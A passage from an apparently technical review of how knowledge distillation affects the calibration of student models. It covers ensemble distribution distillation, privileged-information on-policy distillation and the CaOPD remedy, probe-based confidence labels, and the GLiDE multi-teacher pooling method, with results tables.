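Learning the spread improved calibration on all three sets with little or no loss of accuracy. It also helped the student recognise unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-100 models were tested on separating their usual images from another collection, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The group's disagreement scored 88.4 and the student that learned the spread scored 83.8. The student that learned only the average scored 73.8, slightly worse than a single network (75.6).

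The student trained on the spread was still less well calibrated than the group on the two harder sets. Malinin and colleagues think a Dirichlet distribution is too simple to represent some patterns of disagreement, such as two opposing camps. In a test on artificial data, the student also predicted little disagreement far from its training examples, where the group disagreed strongly. The researchers fixed this by adding training examples from that region. A student trained on a discussion might likewise need to train on contested questions to learn where its teachers disagree.

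Later work extended the idea towards language models. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapted the method to problems with many possible answers. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained Dirichlet students to classify text. With one kind of teacher, the Dirichlet students were better calibrated than ordinary students, but with another, the ordinary students remained competitive.

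In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small student to predict how much the meaning of a language model's answers will vary when it answers the same question many times. The student makes this prediction from the question alone, before the language model writes anything. On two question sets, it predicted which answers would be false about as well as repeated sampling did. The variation comes from one model, but the same approach might work with the first answers of several agents. The student would then tell a user that the agents were likely to disagree, but not what their objections would be.

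### The full distribution or the top choice

For students with one teacher, calibration depends heavily on how much of the teacher's distribution they learn from. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students with 198 million parameters to predict the next token of web text. The teachers were well calibrated (ECE between 0.4% and 0.6%), and so were the students that learned the teacher's full probabilities. Students that learned only the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and longer training worsened their calibration while improving that of the other students.

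If a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a student trained only on the teacher's top choice sees "yes" every time and learns to give it a probability near 1. Busbridge and colleagues found that these students were well calibrated for predicting the teacher's top choice but not for predicting the correct answer.

A consensus label is the top choice of a group, so a student trained on consensus labels may become overconfident in the same way. Labels from an answer key don't have this problem in principle, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match how often each answer is correct. This may partly explain why the student in the medical audit became better calibrated even as more of its steps were wrong.

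Most teachers generate text by sampling, so a teacher that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 will write "no" in about 40% of its attempts. A student could in principle learn the right proportions from many such examples. Cui and Pei (2026) report in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that this works poorly with one sampled response per question. Each student's answers vary too little, while separately trained students differ substantially from each other. Some of the uncertainty therefore appears only as differences between students, so someone using one student can't see it.

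Cui and Pei recommend averaging several responses from the teacher, which reduces the noise in proportion to the number of responses. They prove this for linear regression and report fewer hallucinations in language models. Averaging works for random variation within one teacher, but with several teachers it would again hide whether they disagreed.

### A teacher with extra information

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities, but the teacher may be confident because of something the student can't see. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies methods in which the same model is both teacher and student. As the student, it gets only a question x, while as the teacher it also gets extra information z, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker. The student writes an answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the teacher's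 probabilities are used to score every token, including the stated confidence.

Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it has the extra information z. The right confidence for the teacher depends on z, so no rule that uses only x can reproduce it exactly. The best such rule, measured by squared error, gives the average of μ_T(x, z) over the possible values of z.

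On average, the extra information z also narrows the teacher's distribution over solutions, lowering its entropy. A student that imitates the teacher therefore learns to be more confident than its own information justifies.

Finally, z is meant to help the teacher, so the teacher's average chance of success is higher than μ(x), and the confidence that the student learns to copy is too high. This last step is the most important part of the explanation for overconfidence. If z misled the teacher as often as it helped, the average could equal μ(x), and the student could still learn the right level of confidence.

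Suppose a student solves problems like the one about pens 60% of the time. A copy of the student that has "36 − 5 = 31" in its prompt will be right almost every time and can reasonably state a confidence near 100%. If the student learns to state the same confidence, it will be overconfident by about 40 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on science questions and tool use. The table shows results for one distillation method with and without their remedy, CaOPD.

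| Model and task | Confidence before | Confidence after distillation | ECE before | ECE after distillation | ECE with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% | 97.2% | 0.587 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% | 99.6% | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% | 88.2% | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% | 98.1% | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.177 |

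The paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but the expected calibration error fell in all four cases. Confidence rose, as expected, but accuracy rose more. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that distillation pushes stated confidence towards 100% whatever the student's ability. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence after distillation was close to 100% at every size.

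When almost every answer has the same confidence, a user can't use it to choose which answers to check. With Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a correct answer had a strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 40% to 9%. This measure fell in two of the four cases and rose in the other two.

CaOPD replaces the confidence that the student learns to state with the student's own success rate on each training question. To measure that rate, the student answers the question several times (eight was enough) and a checker records the share of correct answers. Training inserts this rate into both the student's text and the teacher's extra information, and leaves the reasoning tokens unchanged. Accuracy rose in three of the four cases and never fell by more than 0.4 points.

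The remedy is incomplete. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, average confidence came within 0.7 points of accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.228 because overconfident and underconfident answers cancelled out in the average. On science questions, the same model became underconfident, with average confidence of 38.2% and accuracy of 50.0%. The method also needs a way to check answers during training. For open-ended questions, the paper suggests using the consistency of the student's answers instead.

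An agent that writes its final answer after reading other agents' solutions is in a similar position to this teacher, because its confidence may rest on solutions the student will never read. Zhang and colleagues did not test discussions, however. Multi-Agent Protocol Distillation is even closer to their setting, because its teacher is a copy of the student that can read the record of a group's search.

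*MAD-OPD* treats the discussion transcript as privileged information. Its loss for tool use keeps training stable despite the resulting gap between teachers and student, but doesn't address whether the student's confidence is justified.

The bias may be smaller with a discussion than with a worked solution, because the other agents can be wrong. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, discussion barely changed the agents' average accuracy, so the transcript would often give little help. But discussion can make confidence less accurate. In *Refine and Align* (2025), adding rounds of discussion raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.188 for a group of agents answering questions about images. A student that copies answers from the last round could learn confidence that came from the discussion rather than from better evidence.

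### Finding a better confidence label

A teacher can also be badly calibrated without any extra information. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026), the teacher is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student has 86 million parameters and chooses among options without writing any reasoning. Brown and Russell trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations, to predict the correct option. They then trained one student on the teacher's probabilities and another on the probe's. These are the results on algebra questions with five options:

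| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% |

Training on the probe reduced the student's overconfidence from about 21 points to 6. The other student learned the teacher's full distribution over the options, much as Busbridge and colleagues' well-calibrated students learned a full distribution over tokens, but here the teacher's distribution was overconfident. Learning the full distribution helps only if the teacher's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

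This is weak evidence about calibration in general. Average confidence can match accuracy even when the ECE is high, and both students scored only slightly above the 20% expected from random guessing. The probe also learned from correct answers, and its student was no more accurate over four benchmarks than a student trained on the correct answers alone (an average of 46.3% compared with 46.7%).

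*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to models that write out their reasoning. Qwen3-14B answered factual questions and stated its confidence as a number from 1 to 100. On four question sets, these numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.178 and 0.661. A probe that read the model's internal activations just before the answer had an ECE between 0.014 and 0.078.

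They then used the probe's scores to change the confidence stated in the model's own traces. In one trace, the model guesses that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the correct answer is Glasgow, and states a confidence of 85. The edit lowers the confidence to 66 but keeps the same reasoning and wrong answer. Another model rejected traces whose wording clashed with the new number. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining traces produced a student that states its confidence without needing the probe.

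The researchers trained other students on different confidence labels. The table shows each student's ECE on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and its average ECE on three other datasets.

| Confidence label in the training traces | TriviaQA | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original number | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of its sampled answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
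| Share of its sampled answers that agreed | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| The probe's score for the trace | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| The probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

All five students were about equally accurate, so the choice of label mainly changed their confidence. The student that learned the original numbers stayed about as overconfident as the original model. The training also used traces with wrong answers, like the one about York. Filtering out wrong answers would remove these traces, which are the best examples of when to be unsure.

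CaOPD also uses the share of correct answers as its label. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, this label estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did, but training on it produced a less well-calibrated student. They suggest that the student can learn to reproduce what the model's activations already encode, but can only memorise the rest for each training question. Their tasks and training method differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so it is unclear whether a probe would also improve CaOPD.

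For a group of teachers, the obvious confidence label would be the share of agents that agreed before the discussion. Here the label used agreement among answers from a single model, and it still cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar question sets by more than half. But agreement among strong teachers reflects what they know, and a weaker student could copy their confidence without having their knowledge. The student's own success rate or activations would be a safer source for the label.

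A single model's own confidence signals can also miss errors that it makes consistently. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every measure of confidence stayed high, averaging between 0.65 and 0.89. Different models might disagree about such a question, but a student that learns its confidence only from itself would miss that warning.

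### Calibrated answers without reasoning

A student can have accurate confidence without writing any reasoning. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that receives a question and a list of possible answers and gives each answer a probability in a single step. One of its teachers reasons in writing before answering. When that teacher is less than 80% confident without reasoning, the student learns from the average of the teacher's probabilities with and without reasoning. The reasoning therefore affects the probabilities the student learns from, but the student never sees the reasoning text.

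In the last stage of training, several teachers contribute. The pooled target is

P(answer k) ∝ Π p_t(k)^λ_t, multiplied over the teachers t

where p_t(k) is teacher t's probability for answer k, and the weights λ_t depend on the type of task. This method hides disagreement too. With equal weights of one third, teachers that say 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give a pooled probability of 0.60, and teachers that say 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.61. For "I don't know" answers, however, the targets come from the student's own confidence instead of the teachers' uncertainty.

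The 27-billion-parameter student ranked first among 225 models on a benchmark with hidden questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.0%, and its average confidence of 82.6% was close to its accuracy of 81.5%. Calibration was worse on knowledge questions, where the ECE was 7.5%. Smaller students learned to match the full output distribution of a later 27-billion-parameter version, whose ECE was 2.1%. The ECE was 1.7% for the 9-billion-parameter student, 6.6% for the 2-billion one and 7.6% for the 0.8-billion one. Training a very small student to match a well-calibrated teacher therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration.

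A user can set a threshold on these probabilities and accept only the answers that meet it. At a threshold of 80%, Allahyar and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter student answers 68% of the questions and gets 95.0% of those right. The other 5% would come with no reasoning in which a reader could find the mistake. Questions below the threshold could go to a group of models that leaves a written discussion. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a small calibrated model passes uncertain questions to a larger one, but they haven't tested it.
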